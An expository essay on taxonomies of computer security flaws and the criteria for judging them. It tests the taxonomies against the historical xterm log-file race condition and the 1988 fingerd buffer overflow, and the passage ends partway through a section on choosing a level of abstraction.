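# Adequacy criteria for security flaw taxonomies and why none has met them

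## Two security flaws and the reasons for sorting flaws into types

A taxonomy of security flaws is a set of categories for the weaknesses that let people break into or misuse computer systems, with rules for assigning each weakness to a category. The earliest well-known ones date from the mid-1970s, when two American research projects, RISOS at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and Protection Analysis at the University of Southern California, collected and sorted flaws from the operating systems of the day. RISOS used seven categories, while Protection Analysis started with ten and ended with four. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) recount this history in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* and then present their own taxonomy, which they filled with 50 documented cases.

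In the 1990s researchers also began to write down criteria for a good taxonomy and to check published taxonomies against them. For instance, a taxonomy should put every flaw in exactly one category, and different people using it should classify a flaw the same way. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) runs such a check using two flaws in Unix programs, one in xterm and one in fingerd. Both flaws are small and well documented, and they work in quite different ways, which makes them good test cases.

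### Policies, flaws and attacks

Whether something counts as a flaw depends on the system's security policy, the set of rules for what the system should allow, such as who may log in, who may read which file, and who may change the list of passwords. Bishop and Bailey base their definitions on this policy. They model a computer as moving through a series of states, each a description of everything on the machine at one moment. The policy divides the states into authorized and unauthorized ones. A vulnerable state is an authorized state from which someone can reach an unauthorized state using only authorized steps. That unauthorized state is called a compromised state, and an attack is the sequence of steps that leads to it. A vulnerability is whatever distinguishes vulnerable states from all the others.

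On this account, a flaw is a property of the system that a person may exploit in an attack, so a machine can remain in a vulnerable state for years without anything going wrong.

Krsul (1998), in *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, quotes these definitions and objects that they are difficult to apply to real systems such as Unix or Windows NT. Which states are safe depends on what each program is meant to do, so every program may need its own list of safe states, and that list has to account for the program's environment, including the user. Krsul therefore defines a vulnerability without referring to states, as an error in the specification, development or configuration of software that allows the running software to violate the security policy. The definition is broad. One of Krsul's examples is a mistake in a single line of code, where a programmer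 cut a Java package name at the first full stop instead of the last. Another is a system that accepts only capital letters in an eight-character password, because its designers assumed that no computer could ever try all the combinations.

Both definitions need a policy, but often nobody has written one. Krsul gives the example of a web browser. Its user expects it to leave unrelated files alone, but the operating system has no such rule and lets the browser change any file that the user could change. Landwehr and colleagues argue that a personal computer with no security policy can still have a security flaw, because its owner has expectations, such as that a newly bought program will not delete everything on the disk. They also point out that letting people install their own software looks like a flaw in an air traffic control system, while forbidding it on a home computer would be absurd.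 This dependence on policy and expectations makes it hard to recognize and sort flaws by reading code alone.

Authors use "flaw" and "vulnerability" to mean much the same thing, a property of a system that lets someone violate its security policy. They agree less about "taxonomy". Krsul reserves the word for schemes that explain or predict something about the things they sort, and calls the rest classification schemes. Most other writers use it for any set of categories with rules for applying them.

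### The xterm log-file flaw

Unix records who owns each file and who may read or change it, but it skips the access checks for one account, root. Some programs need root's privileges even when an ordinary user starts them, so Unix allows a program file to be marked setuid. A setuid program runs with the privileges of the file's owner, whoever starts it. If the owner is root, only the program's own checks prevent an ordinary user from using it to read or change any file on the machine.

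xterm provides a terminal window in the X Window System, the graphical system of Unix workstations. On many machines it ran setuid with root as its owner. It could also keep a log, adding everything that appeared in the window to a file of the user's choice. Since root can write anywhere, xterm had to find out whether the user could write to that file too. DOVES (1998), a database of flaws at the University of California, Davis, describes how it did this. xterm first called access, a Unix function that reports whether the person who started the program may write to the file with a given name. If the answer was yes, xterm called open with the same name and began to write.

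Both calls take a name, and a name can come to stand for a different file between one call and the next. An attack goes like this:

1. The attacker creates an ordinary file in his or her own directory and tells xterm to use it as the log.
2. xterm calls access. The file belongs to the attacker, so the answer is yes.
3. Before xterm gets any further, another program of the attacker's deletes the file and puts a link in its place, with the same name, that leads to the system's password file.
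4. xterm calls open. It is running as root, so Unix opens the password file without complaint.
5. xterm adds the contents of the window to the password file. The attacker decides what appears in the window, and can make it a line that creates a new account with root's privileges.

Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two programs acts first. The gap between the two calls is short, but the attacker can try again.

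The case fits Bishop and Bailey's definitions well. People may delete their own files and make links, and root may open anything, so each step is legitimate on its own. Together, the steps let an ordinary user rewrite the password file, which no sensible policy allows. When the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, warned of the flaw in November 1993, it said that nobody could exploit a copy of xterm that ran without special privileges or could not keep logs. Those conditions distinguish vulnerable states from the others, as the definition requires. The official patch switched logging off, and CERT cautioned that a variation of the flaw remained for anyone who switched it back on. To fix the cause, DOVES recommends that xterm give up its root privileges just before it opens the file and take them back afterwards, so that Unix itself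 applies the user's limits when xterm opens the file.

### The fingerd flaw

On the evening of 2 November 1988, someone released a worm on the Internet, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. According to Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, it eventually reached thousands of computers and disrupted the network for days. It got in by guessing passwords and by using a debugging option that many sites had left active in their mail software. It also got in through fingerd, which Seeley (1989), in *A Tour of the Worm*, considered probably its neatest trick.

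finger is a Unix utility for looking people up: full name, office, telephone extension. fingerd is the program that runs in the background and answers such requests from other machines. It read each request with gets, a routine from the standard library of the C programming language, which copies incoming characters into memory and never checks whether they fit. fingerd had set aside 512 bytes for the request, a byte being the space for one character. This space lay on the stack, the part of memory where a running program keeps its temporary data. The stack also holds return addresses. When a program enters a routine, the machine notes the place to which it must go back once the routine ends, and it keeps this note a little further along from the routine's own data.

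The worm sent 536 bytes. Most of them were instructions in the machine language of the VAX, a common computer of the time. The extra 24 ran past the end of the space and overwrote what lay beyond it, including the return address, with values supplied by the worm. This had no effect until fingerd's main routine finished and the machine jumped to the return address, which now pointed back into the request itself. The machine then ran the worm's instructions, which started a shell, the Unix program that accepts typed commands, with its input connected to the worm over the network. The worm used the shell to build a 99-line starter program, which fetched the rest of the worm.

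This is called a buffer overflow, a buffer being the space set aside for incoming data. Unlike the xterm attack, this one does not require an account on the machine. The repair in DOVES changes one line, replacing gets with fgets, a similar routine that takes a limit on the number of characters.

The worm also reached computers made by Sun Microsystems. Seeley found that Sun's fingerd was just as vulnerable as the VAX's, but that the worm carried no version of this attack for Sun machines. Spafford reports that on a Sun the 536 bytes only made fingerd crash. Both kinds of machine therefore had the same flaw, but this attack succeeded only on the VAX. A taxonomy of flaws should treat the two servers alike, even though a taxonomy of attacks has reason to separate them.

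### What people wanted from a taxonomy

One reason for sorting flaws was to create a usable record of them. The Protection Analysis project collected more than a hundred errors from six operating systems, but Landwehr and colleagues report that the project never published the collection, which no longer exists. Their own 50 cases had all appeared before, scattered across books, newsletters and mailing lists. Bishop and Bailey likewise list first among their goals a historical record that system designers can use to anticipate flaws in their own work.

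Sorting flaws into types lets people count them, and Landwehr and colleagues explain how an organization can use the counts. If most flaws are accidents, it should spend its money on code review and testing. If programmers planted most of the serious ones, review will help much less, and the organization should hire more trustworthy people and put more effort into trying to break its own systems. In their sample, 38 of the 50 flaws entered during development, before the first release, but they warn against generalizing from these numbers because they did not choose the cases at random.

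Counts of this kind are now routine. MITRE, a non-profit organization that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, publishes a yearly ranking of the most dangerous types. The out-of-bounds write, the general type that includes the fingerd flaw, ranks fifth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). MITRE links it to 12 flaws in a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, more than for any of the four types ranked above it. Classic buffer overflow and stack-based buffer overflow also joined the list that year as separate entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). The fingerd flaw would also fit either of these types, so the size of a count depends on how the types are defined.

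Sorting flaws into types was also meant to help people detect them. A person who knows the general pattern of a flaw can look for it elsewhere, and the worm showed the harm in not doing so. Seeley writes that in May 1988 students at Santa Cruz apparently broke into a system through a similar overflow in the finger program. The system administrator there noticed that the finger server had the same problem, but Berkeley, which distributed the software, seems never to have logged a report. After the worm, the Berkeley group searched its servers for gets and, according to Spafford, found it in only two, fingerd and one other. Protection Analysis had aimed to automate such searches in the 1970s, but its method proved hard to automate. Bishop and Bailey add that descriptions of flaws should also enable a monitoring program to detect when someone is exploiting one.

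The most ambitious aim was to predict unseen flaws. Krsul takes as his model the periodic table, which chemists have used to generalize about groups of elements and to predict undiscovered ones. A flaw taxonomy with the same power would have gaps, and an analyst could look for the flaws that belonged there. Bishop and Bailey take as their model the biological classification of plants and animals. A short series of labels, from kingdom down to genus in their description, gives each species one fixed place, so two animals of the same kind always end up in the same groups. They want each flaw to have its own unique place, partly because people could then tell how many instances of a larger class they already know.

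This was possible for elements and species because each had an underlying cause that explained the grouping. The charge of an element's atomic nucleus determines its place in the table and much of its chemistry. For species, the cause is descent. Krsul writes that modern biologists consider animals similar because they belong to one class, having a common ancestor, rather than putting them in one class because they are similar.

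It is less obvious what could serve as the basis for sorting flaws. Landwehr and colleagues describe an older Unix flaw with nearly the same mechanism as the one in xterm. The program mkdir, running as root, created a directory and then, in a separate step, made the user its owner. A user who replaced the directory with a link to the password file between the two steps became the owner of the password file. Yet the two flaws need not share a history. Landwehr and colleagues think that mkdir's author probably knew about the gap but could not close it in that version of Unix, while xterm's programmers may just have overlooked theirs. The overflows look a little more like a family, since gets brings the same hazard into every program that calls it. Landwehr and colleagues hold that a taxonomy always contains a theory of the things it sorts, whether or not its makers intended one. Do flaws have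 types for such a theory to describe, as elements and species do, or only groupings that suit the purpose of whoever sorts them?

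## What the criteria require and who set them

Landwehr and colleagues chose their categories to help the people who build and run systems decide where to look for flaws. They asked three questions about each flaw: how it entered the system (genesis), when it entered (time of introduction), and where in the system it sits (location). Each question has its own set of categories, and every flaw gets a place in all three sets.

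Genesis, the most elaborate, first separates deliberate flaws from accidental ones. Deliberate flaws include Trojan horses, which are programs that appear useful but abuse the rights of whoever runs them, and trapdoors, which are hidden code that lets a person past the normal checks. For example, a programmer of cash machines could make the machine accept 9999 as the PIN for any card. For accidental flaws, Landwehr and colleagues compare a computer's protections to fences with guarded gates. A validation error is like a lazy gatekeeper who fails to check all of a traveler's credentials. A serialization error is like a gatekeeper who checks everything, then gets distracted and forgets the result. The xterm flaw, in which a file name changed its meaning between check and use, fits naturally here. A domain error is like a hole in the fence, as when a user creates a new file and finds somebody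 else's deleted data in it.

Including subdivisions, genesis has 13 categories, time of introduction has 5, and location has 11. That makes 715 possible combinations for a collection of 50 flaws.

### What Landwehr and colleagues asked of their own taxonomy

Landwehr and colleagues had only partly adopted the criteria by which later critics judged their taxonomy. They say that its subdivisions are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive "where feasible", but that this is often infeasible, especially at the finer levels, and that they cannot guarantee a complete set of categories. They included a category only if it might help an analyst find flaws or a developer prevent them. They do not require that different people classify the same flaw in the same way.

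Their handling of awkward cases fits these modest aims. They admit that failures to check a user's identity could count as validation errors, but they keep a separate category for them because they had seen so many. Covert channels are paths for passing information that a system's designers never intended, such as signaling a password through the names of files. They still class these channels as intentional flaws because the channels often arise in services that the designers did intend. Two of the 50 flaws have a second genesis category. One is a compiler (a program that translates source code for the machine) that secretly inserted a trapdoor into the Unix password check. They class it mainly as a self-copying Trojan horse and secondarily as a trapdoor.

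The classifiers put nine of the 50 flaws in the two genesis categories labeled "other". When the time or place of a flaw's introduction was hard to determine, they chose the most probable category and added a question mark. This is a sensible way to keep records, but a second team could easily have chosen differently.

### Six characteristics of a satisfactory taxonomy

Howard and Longstaff, who had to compare records made by others, set out a longer list of criteria in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (1998). They drew on their work with the CERT Coordination Center, classifying incidents reported to it from 1989 through 1997. They complain that organizations cannot combine their security data because each uses its own terms. If two response teams file the same kind of break-in under different headings, the combined totals mean very little, so agreement between classifiers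 matters much more to Howard and Longstaff than it did to Landwehr and colleagues.

According to Howard and Longstaff, the categories of a satisfactory taxonomy are:

- mutually exclusive: they do not overlap, so choosing one rules out the rest;
- exhaustive: together they include all possibilities;
- unambiguous: they are clear and precise enough that classification is not uncertain, whoever does it;
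- repeatable: classifying the same thing again gives the same result, whoever does it;
- accepted: they are logical and intuitive, so that people could come to approve of them generally;
- useful: people can gain insight into the field from them.

They say the list comes from their own experience and cite page 34 of Edward Amoroso's 1994 textbook. They do not argue for any of the six criteria.

Howard and Longstaff then review earlier schemes. Lists of terms do worst. Such lists often include both "virus" and "logic bomb", for instance, although a virus may contain a logic bomb, which is code that lies dormant until some event triggers it. The taxonomy of Landwehr and colleagues does little better, and Howard and Longstaff call it primarily a sophisticated list. They object that terms such as "Trojan horse" have no accepted definition, that the "other" categories suggest the list may be incomplete,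 and that a real attack would fall into several categories.

The point about definitions is fair, but the one about attacks is weaker because Landwehr and colleagues set out to classify flaws rather than attacks. The 1988 worm was deliberate but exploited accidental errors, so it has no single genesis as a whole, though the missing length check in fingerd may well have one. Howard and Longstaff partly concede this when they write that Landwehr and colleagues would probably want people to classify the parts of an attack separately.

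### Howard's scheme for attacks and incidents

Howard's own scheme avoids the problem by describing an attack as a chain. In the 1998 version, an attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability and perform an action on a target, which produces an unauthorized result that serves an objective. Howard and Longstaff supply a short list of categories for each link. The xterm attack, for example, might be classified as script or program (tool), implementation (vulnerability), modify (action), data (target) and increased access (result). An action and its target make up an event, and the links from tool to result make up an attack. An incident includes one or more attacks, along with the attacker and the objective. The first version, from Howard's 1997 doctoral thesis, had five links: attackers, tools, access, results and objectives. The 1998 version replaced "access" with vulnerability, action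 and target. It also added two tools, physical attack and information exchange (which covers talking people into giving away secrets), and one result, increased access. Krsul objected that the first version lists "autonomous agent" and "toolkit" as separate tools, although a toolkit may contain autonomous agents. The 1998 version still lists them separately.

### Krsul's demands on features

Krsul thought that many such troubles began before anyone chose a category. To classify a flaw, a person first has to observe something about it, such as which object it affects or what kind of input triggers it. Biologists call these properties taxonomic characters, and "feature" is the plainer word. Following the zoologist George Gaylord Simpson, who wanted such properties to be readily and objectively observable, Krsul sets four requirements for a feature:

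- objectivity: the observer reads it from the object and does not supply it from personal judgment;
- determinism: there is a clear procedure for extracting it;
- repeatability: several people who extract it independently agree on its value;
- specificity: the value is unique and unambiguous.

The amount of space that fingerd set aside for a request meets all four criteria, since anyone with the source code can look it up, but the programmer's carelessness meets none of them.

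Krsul holds that a classification that breaks any of these requirements is unrepeatable, controversial or misleading, and finds such breaches in several published schemes, including those of Howard and of Landwehr and colleagues. Krsul also quotes with approval a remark that a good taxonomist, like a tennis player or a musician, works best without too much introspection. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for a clear procedure, though it may describe how experts work.

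A classifier assigns a flaw to a category by answering questions about its features. The questions are often arranged in a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question until the classifier reaches a category. Krsul's rule is that each question should have only one ground of division, the respect in which it divides things, which scholastic philosophers called the *fundamentum divisionis*. "Does the animal have legs or hair?" breaks this rule and is useless for sorting dogs from wolves or anything else in the dog family, because each animal has both. "Is it a race condition or a configuration problem?" has the same defect, since a flaw might be both. A question may still use several features, as long as the ground of division stays the same.

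### Lough's collection and the lists compared

Lough's doctoral thesis, *A Taxonomy of Computer Attacks with Applications to Wireless Networks* (2001), combined existing lists of the properties a taxonomy should have. It also combined earlier taxonomies into a simpler one called VERDICT. In *Bug Taxonomies* (2003), a paper for software testers, Vijayaraghavan and Kaner say that Lough's combined list has about 18 properties, and they mention seven: accepted, appropriate, comprehensible, complete, mutually exclusive, unambiguous and useful.

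The table sets the lists side by side. A dash means the authors do not state the demand, except in the last column, where it means only that Vijayaraghavan and Kaner do not mention it.

| Demand | Landwehr and colleagues | Howard and Longstaff, citing Amoroso | Krsul | Lough, according to Vijayaraghavan and Kaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | where feasible | yes | one value per feature | yes |
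| Exhaustive | where feasible | yes | – | yes ("completeness") |
| Unambiguous | – | yes | for features | yes |
| Repeatable | – | yes | for features | – |
| Accepted | – | yes | – | yes |
| Useful | for finding and preventing flaws | for insight into the field | for explanation and prediction | yes |
| Other demands | similar flaws go together | – | objectivity, a clear procedure | appropriate, comprehensible |

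Exclusivity and usefulness appear in every column, though Krsul requires exclusivity only for the values of a feature. Authors also differ on what a taxonomy should be useful for. Such lists have kept growing, and Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen (2024) collected them again, this time for software engineering, in *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes*.

### The four core criteria stated exactly

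Mutual exclusivity, exhaustiveness, unambiguity and repeatability are the criteria that critics can test most directly. Exclusivity and exhaustiveness are conditions on sets. Let F be the set of flaws to classify, and let C₁, …, Cₙ be the categories, each containing some of the flaws in F.

**Mutually exclusive:** Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j. No two categories have a flaw in common.

**Exhaustive:** C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ = F. The categories together contain every flaw.

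Exclusivity allows each flaw at most one category, and exhaustiveness requires at least one, so a taxonomy with both puts each flaw in exactly one. Whether a taxonomy meets these criteria depends on which flaws F contains. A scheme may cover all 50 flaws its authors collected but have no category for a 51st.

When a scheme classifies by several attributes, the conditions apply to each attribute separately. Landwehr and colleagues can therefore give a flaw both a genesis and a location without breaking exclusivity. Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, also satisfy it when they sort each intrusion by both the intruder's technique and the result.

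A taxonomy is **unambiguous** if, for every flaw in F and every category, the category's definition and the facts about the flaw determine whether the flaw belongs. This is a condition on wording. The formulas above presuppose it, because a vague definition does not specify a definite set, and people may then be unable to tell whether two categories overlap.

Some authors seem to read this criterion more strictly, as requiring the definitions to always point to a single category. On that reading, an unambiguous taxonomy is exclusive and exhaustive by definition, so the list includes the same requirement twice. The weaker reading, which tests each definition separately, keeps the criteria distinct.

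A taxonomy is **repeatable** if everyone who classifies any given flaw puts it in the same category every time. This depends on how people apply the definitions, so someone has to test it by giving the same flaws to several people, or to one person twice, and comparing the answers. Studying the definitions alone can't establish it.

### Which criteria imply which

A taxonomy can meet all four core criteria and still be useless. Suppose someone sorts flaws by the first letter of the program's name, with A to M in one category and N to Z in the other. The fingerd flaw goes in the first category and the xterm flaw in the second. This scheme is exclusive, unambiguous, and repeatable, and it is exhaustive as long as every program's name starts with a letter.

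Small changes to the scheme show that exclusivity and exhaustiveness are separate criteria. If we drop the N to Z category, the scheme is still exclusive, but xterm no longer fits in any category. If the categories instead run from A to P and from M to Z, the scheme is exhaustive, but mkdir fits in both categories.

Exhaustiveness is also the easiest criterion to meet formally, since anyone can add an "other" category for whatever the rest leave out. This always satisfies the definition, but it may not achieve anything. Vijayaraghavan and Kaner report that Lough quoted Landwehr in support of the idea and then called the usefulness of such a category debatable. Howard and Longstaff apply the test only to the named categories, as their complaint about Landwehr and colleagues shows. The two sides may be testing different sets of categories, one with "other" and one without.

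Exclusive and exhaustive categories can still be ambiguous. For example, if a taxonomy divides flaws into "serious flaws" and "all other flaws", every flaw belongs to exactly one category under any precise definition of "serious". Without such a definition, nobody can tell which category many flaws belong to.

A clear definition does not guarantee repeatable answers either. "Planted on purpose" is clear enough, but two careful people may disagree about a suspicious line of code because neither knows what the programmer intended. People can also agree without a clear definition. If the head of a team tells everyone to file doubtful cases as validation errors, the team's results will look highly repeatable, but an outsider with only the written definitions will get different results. This is why the phrase "whoever does it" matters in Howard and Longstaff's definition.

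Overlapping categories make classification less repeatable when classifiers must choose only one. The categories "flaws in programs that run as root" and "flaws in programs that keep a log" are both clear, and the xterm flaw belongs to both. If classifiers may tick both boxes, they will all do so. If they may tick only one, the definitions give them no reason to prefer either, and they will probably split. A tie-breaking rule can fix this. For example, Landwehr and colleagues assign a flaw that shows up in source code to the specification if the code clearly does what the specification says. Such a rule in effect rewrites the definitions so that they no longer overlap.

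Categories based on a feature that meets Krsul's requirements are mutually exclusive and repeatable. Suppose that a feature v gives each flaw exactly one value, as specificity demands, and that there is one category for each value, so that Cᵢ contains the flaws for which v(f) = vᵢ. No flaw can then be in two categories, because v would need two values for it, and people who agree on a flaw's value also agree on its category. The categories may still not be exhaustive, since a flaw may have a value that nobody listed. Exhaustiveness is the only core criterion with no counterpart among Krsul's four requirements. The main difficulty is finding features that meet these requirements and also reveal something interesting about flaws.

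Acceptance and usefulness are more separate from the other criteria. Howard and Longstaff discuss eight kinds of attack, such as masquerading and abuse of authority, that Peter Neumann and Donn Parker drew from actual cases. They grant that a carefully built list like this could meet all four core criteria, but they expect few people to adopt it because it is not intuitive and does not relate its categories to one another. A list of only three categories of result (corruption, leakage and denial of service) is easy to remember, and many attacks fit just one category, but sorting everything into so few groups gives little insight.

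A taxonomy can also be useful without being mutually exclusive or exhaustive. Vijayaraghavan and Kaner describe one for faults in online shops, with about 45 categories. They say that it is far from complete and will probably never be mutually exclusive, because a fault may have several causes or symptoms. In a small trial, three testers spent ten minutes listing ways a shopping cart could fail and came up with 14. They then spent 15 minutes with a simplified version of the taxonomy and listed 38, including problems with foreign orders and heavy traffic that they had missed before. The second session was longer and the testers had already practiced, so the taxonomy doesn't account for the whole increase. Overlapping categories do little harm in this kind of exercise, since at worst someone thinks of the same fault twice.

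### Howard's concession

Directly below their list of characteristics, Howard and Longstaff write that a taxonomy is an approximation of reality, so even a satisfactory one should be expected to fall short on some of the six. They think this is especially likely when the data are imprecise and uncertain, as computer security data typically are.

If a satisfactory taxonomy may fail some of the criteria, a single failure does not disqualify it. But Howard and Longstaff do not say which characteristics may give way, or by how much, so a critic can excuse a shortfall in one scheme and condemn it in another. They reject lists of terms partly because the terms overlap, yet their own list of tools includes autonomous agents and toolkits, which also overlap. In their defense, lists of terms do badly on nearly all six characteristics, and one pair of overlapping tools is a much smaller fault.

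Landwehr and colleagues had made a similar allowance with the words "where feasible", and they were more specific, expecting trouble at the finer levels of the taxonomy. A single counterexample cannot overturn either pair of conditions. A flaw that fits two categories proves that a scheme is not strictly exclusive, but to decide whether the scheme is bad, we would also need to know how often this happens and how much it matters to its users.

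## One flaw in several categories

Bishop and Bailey used the xterm and fingerd flaws to test whether the categories in three published schemes were mutually exclusive, and they found that each flaw fit more than one category in every scheme.

### The schemes they tested

Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976), in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, set out the RISOS scheme for the people who ran government computers. They had studied three operating systems, from IBM, UNIVAC and the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, and they sorted operating system flaws into seven classes:

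- incomplete parameter validation: the system does not fully check the values that a program hands over with a request;
- inconsistent parameter validation: several routines check the same thing by different rules;
- implicit sharing of privileged or confidential data: one user can read what the system or another user left behind;
- asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization: a value can change between the moment the system checks it and the moment the system uses it;
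- inadequate identification, authorization or authentication: the system does not establish whom or what it is dealing with, or lets people go around its access controls;
- violable prohibition or limit: the manual states a limit that the system does not enforce;
- exploitable logic error: a bug that a user can turn to advantage.

The xterm flaw appears to fit the asynchronous validation class. In Abbott and colleagues' example of that class, a user asks the system to read a file into the user's own part of memory. The system checks the address, then queues the request because the disk is busy. While the request waits, the user changes the address to one inside the operating system, and the system later overwrites its own instructions with the user's data. Abbott and colleagues call this the "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem.

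The Protection Analysis project, which Bishop and Bailey call "Program Analysis", wrote formal patterns for particular kinds of error and searched programs for them. According to Aslam, in *A Taxonomy of Security Faults in the UNIX Operating System*, a 1995 master's thesis at Purdue University, the pattern for values that change between check and use turned up errors in seven of 47 routines of the Multics operating system. Bishop and Bailey worked from Peter Neumann's arrangement of the project's results, which has four main classes:

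- improper protection, with subclasses for a badly chosen initial protection domain (what each program may reach from the start), badly isolated implementation details, improper change, improper naming, and improper deallocation or deletion;
- improper validation;
- improper synchronization, with subclasses for improper indivisibility (something can interrupt an operation that should happen in one piece) and improper sequencing;
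- improper choice of operand or operation.

The project's own final report had instead divided flaws into domain, validation, naming and serialization errors. Aslam remarks that a value that changes between check and use could count as a validation error there. In Neumann's arrangement it is an improper change, which comes under protection. This type of flaw, which includes the xterm flaw, had therefore already moved from one main class to another.

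Aslam set out to avoid such problems. In the thesis, Aslam argues that earlier schemes do not state their criteria clearly, so one fault can fall into several categories. Aslam needed categories that did not overlap because they were to organize a database of Unix flaws. The scheme first divides faults into coding faults, operational faults (such as a program installed with the wrong permissions), and environment faults, which can arise even when every part works as specified. For example, a user of an early version of SunOS could make a link called "-i" to a setuid script. The system passed that name to the shell, which interpreted it as an instruction to start an interactive session. Coding faults include synchronization errors (race conditions or serialization errors) and condition validation errors (missing or wrong checks).

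The scheme also came with a decision procedure. For each category, Aslam wrote one or more yes/no questions, such as whether an attacker exploits the error during a timing window between two operations, and arranged them in a tree. In 1996, Aslam, Krsul and Spafford revised the scheme in *Use of A Taxonomy of Security Faults* and again promised unambiguous classification. Abbott and colleagues had promised much less. They described their taxonomy as a way to group related flaws, and hoped it would help people understand flaws and analyze new systems.

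### The xterm flaw in each scheme

Bishop and Bailey described the xterm flaw from the standpoint of each program involved, then in more general terms, and looked up the matching category for each description.

| How one describes the flaw | Protection Analysis | RISOS | Aslam |
|---|---|---|---|
| From xterm's side | improper change | asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization | access rights validation error |
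| From the side of the attacker's program | improper deallocation or deletion | exploitable logic error; violable prohibition or limit | object installed with incorrect permissions |
| From the operating system's side | improper indivisibility | inconsistent parameter validation | improper or inadequate serialization |
| Operating system, with the directory treated as one object | improper sequencing | asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization | – |
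| At the level of design | improper choice of initial protection domain | inadequate identification, authorization or authentication | – |

Under Protection Analysis, the category of the xterm flaw depends on whether it is viewed from xterm, the attacker's program or the operating system. xterm checks a file name and then uses it, but in between the name comes to refer to another file, which is an improper change. The attacker's program deletes the association between the name and the original file, which should have stayed in place. For the operating system, the flaw is that checking and opening the file are two operations when they should be one.

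The last two rows classify the flaw without the details of the code. A directory is a list of names and the files they stand for, so deleting a file or making a link writes to the directory, while checking or opening a file reads it. At this level, the flaw is a write that comes between two reads, which is improper sequencing. A designer could also argue that the initial protection was wrong because the attacker's program should never have been able to write to that directory. Bishop and Bailey point out that the flaw can't be classified this second way at the level of the code, because the same user runs both xterm and the attacking program, and Unix requires that both can access that user's files.

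The flaw appears in five of the seven classes in the RISOS column. It also appears in five places under Protection Analysis, but these belong to only two of the four main classes, protection and synchronization. Using only the main classes would show much less disagreement, but would also give less information about the flaw.

### The fingerd flaw

The classifications of the fingerd flaw agree better, at least from the point of view of fingerd itself. Protection Analysis classifies it as improper validation, RISOS as incomplete parameter validation, and Aslam as a boundary condition error. All three mean that the program failed to check the length of its input. The classification also stays fairly stable when the flaw is described more generally. If the flaw is that fingerd executed data, the fault is still a missing check, this time on whether the data were meant to be instructions.

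From the viewpoint of the attacker's program, the flaw stays in the same category in Aslam's scheme but changes category in the other two. It becomes an improper choice of operand under Protection Analysis, because the program sends data that is too long, and a violable limit under RISOS. From the operating system's viewpoint, the flaw falls into a new category in all three schemes. Because an outsider's data reached the return address, it is a badly isolated implementation detail under Protection Analysis and inadequate authorization under RISOS. In Aslam's scheme it is an environment fault, because the overflow gives the attacker control only on a machine that keeps return addresses on the stack.

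An overflow can fit two RISOS classes even from a single standpoint. Abbott and colleagues say that a complete check of parameters includes their permitted range of values. Under violable limits, they describe a system that documents the maximum size of a buffer but does nothing when a user exceeds it. If fingerd's manual had stated a limit of 512 characters, the missing check would fit both descriptions equally well.

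### How much two flaws can prove

Bishop and Bailey picked their two examples by hand, but one genuine counterexample is enough to refute exclusivity. They did not claim that overlap is common, and two chosen cases can't be used to estimate how many flaws fit several categories. The cases also don't show that people disagree in practice, since a team may classify the xterm flaw from the perspective of the xterm process without ever considering other perspectives.

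A defender of the schemes could also say that some of the counterexamples are not genuine. In Protection Analysis, improper deallocation or deletion is mainly about things that outlive their use, such as data that one program leaves in memory the system then gives to another. Bishop and Bailey stretch the category to include deleting the link between a name and a file. It is also odd to classify a flaw from the attacker's side, because the attacker's program works as its author intended. Bishop and Bailey define a vulnerability as a property of the system's states, so a category chosen from the attacker's side arguably describes the attack rather than the vulnerability.

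This objection is good, but it rules out only one row of the table. xterm and the operating system both belong to the system under attack, and their rows differ in all three schemes. The same is true of fingerd and its operating system, although the environment fault is doubtful in that case, because the C function gets writes past the end of the buffer however the machine handles return addresses.

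The RISOS researchers recorded a similar case. In early versions of the UNIVAC system, a user could load a bank, a section of a program's memory, before the system had checked the user's right to it. Swapping two sets of instructions fixed the flaw. Abbott and colleagues classified it as an exploitable logic error, but it is also a failure of authorization, and because the check came after the action, it seems to fit inadequate serialization too. "Exploitable logic error" is so broad that it could include most of the flaws in the other six classes.

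### Choosing one point of view

Bishop and Bailey trace the overlaps to two causes, the point of view and the level of abstraction. One line in the instructions could fix the point of view by requiring classifiers to always describe a flaw from the side of the flawed program. Under that rule, the xterm and fingerd flaws each have only one category in each scheme when described at the level of the code.

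But it requires people to agree on which program is flawed. DOVES put the repair for the log-file flaw in xterm. One could equally well repair the operating system by adding a single operation that checks the user's rights and opens the file, with no gap between the two steps. Anyone who prefers this repair will say that xterm's authors did what they could with the tools they had, much as Landwehr and colleagues said of mkdir's authors.

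Krsul makes a related point about a scheme by DeMillo and Mathur, which classifies a fault by the change that corrects it. In Krsul's example, a loop writes one value too many into an array. The programmer can make the array longer, stop the loop one step earlier, or add a test inside the loop. Each repair is correct, so the class of the fault depends on which one the programmer chooses.

Some flaws exist even though no program is flawed. TENEX, an operating system from Bolt Beranek and Newman, checked a password one character at a time and stopped at the first mistake. It also let users find out when a program accessed a missing page (a fixed-size block of memory). A user could therefore place a guess in memory so that the character being tested was the last one on a page and the next page was missing. If the character was right, the checker went on to the missing page, and the user detected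 the access. If it was wrong, the user tried another character.

With 64 possible characters, a password of length N should take up to 64ᴺ guesses. This trick reduced the number to about 64 × N, so for eight characters it fell from roughly 280 trillion to 512. Abbott and colleagues observe that even if someone had proved both the password checker and the page mapper correct, the two together would still have leaked the password. They classified the flaw as implicit sharing of confidential data, a category that describes what goes wrong without requiring a decision about which component was at fault. A rule about the flawed program's point of view could not have been applied until somebody decided which of the two to change. The eventual repair made the checker read the whole password every time.

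### Choosing one level of abstraction

A rule that flaws be classified at the level of the code removes the design row from the table, which contains the most surprising categories. It doesn't change the rows for xterm, the attacker's program and the operating system, because Bishop and Bailey derived all three at that level, so the two rules have to be applied together.

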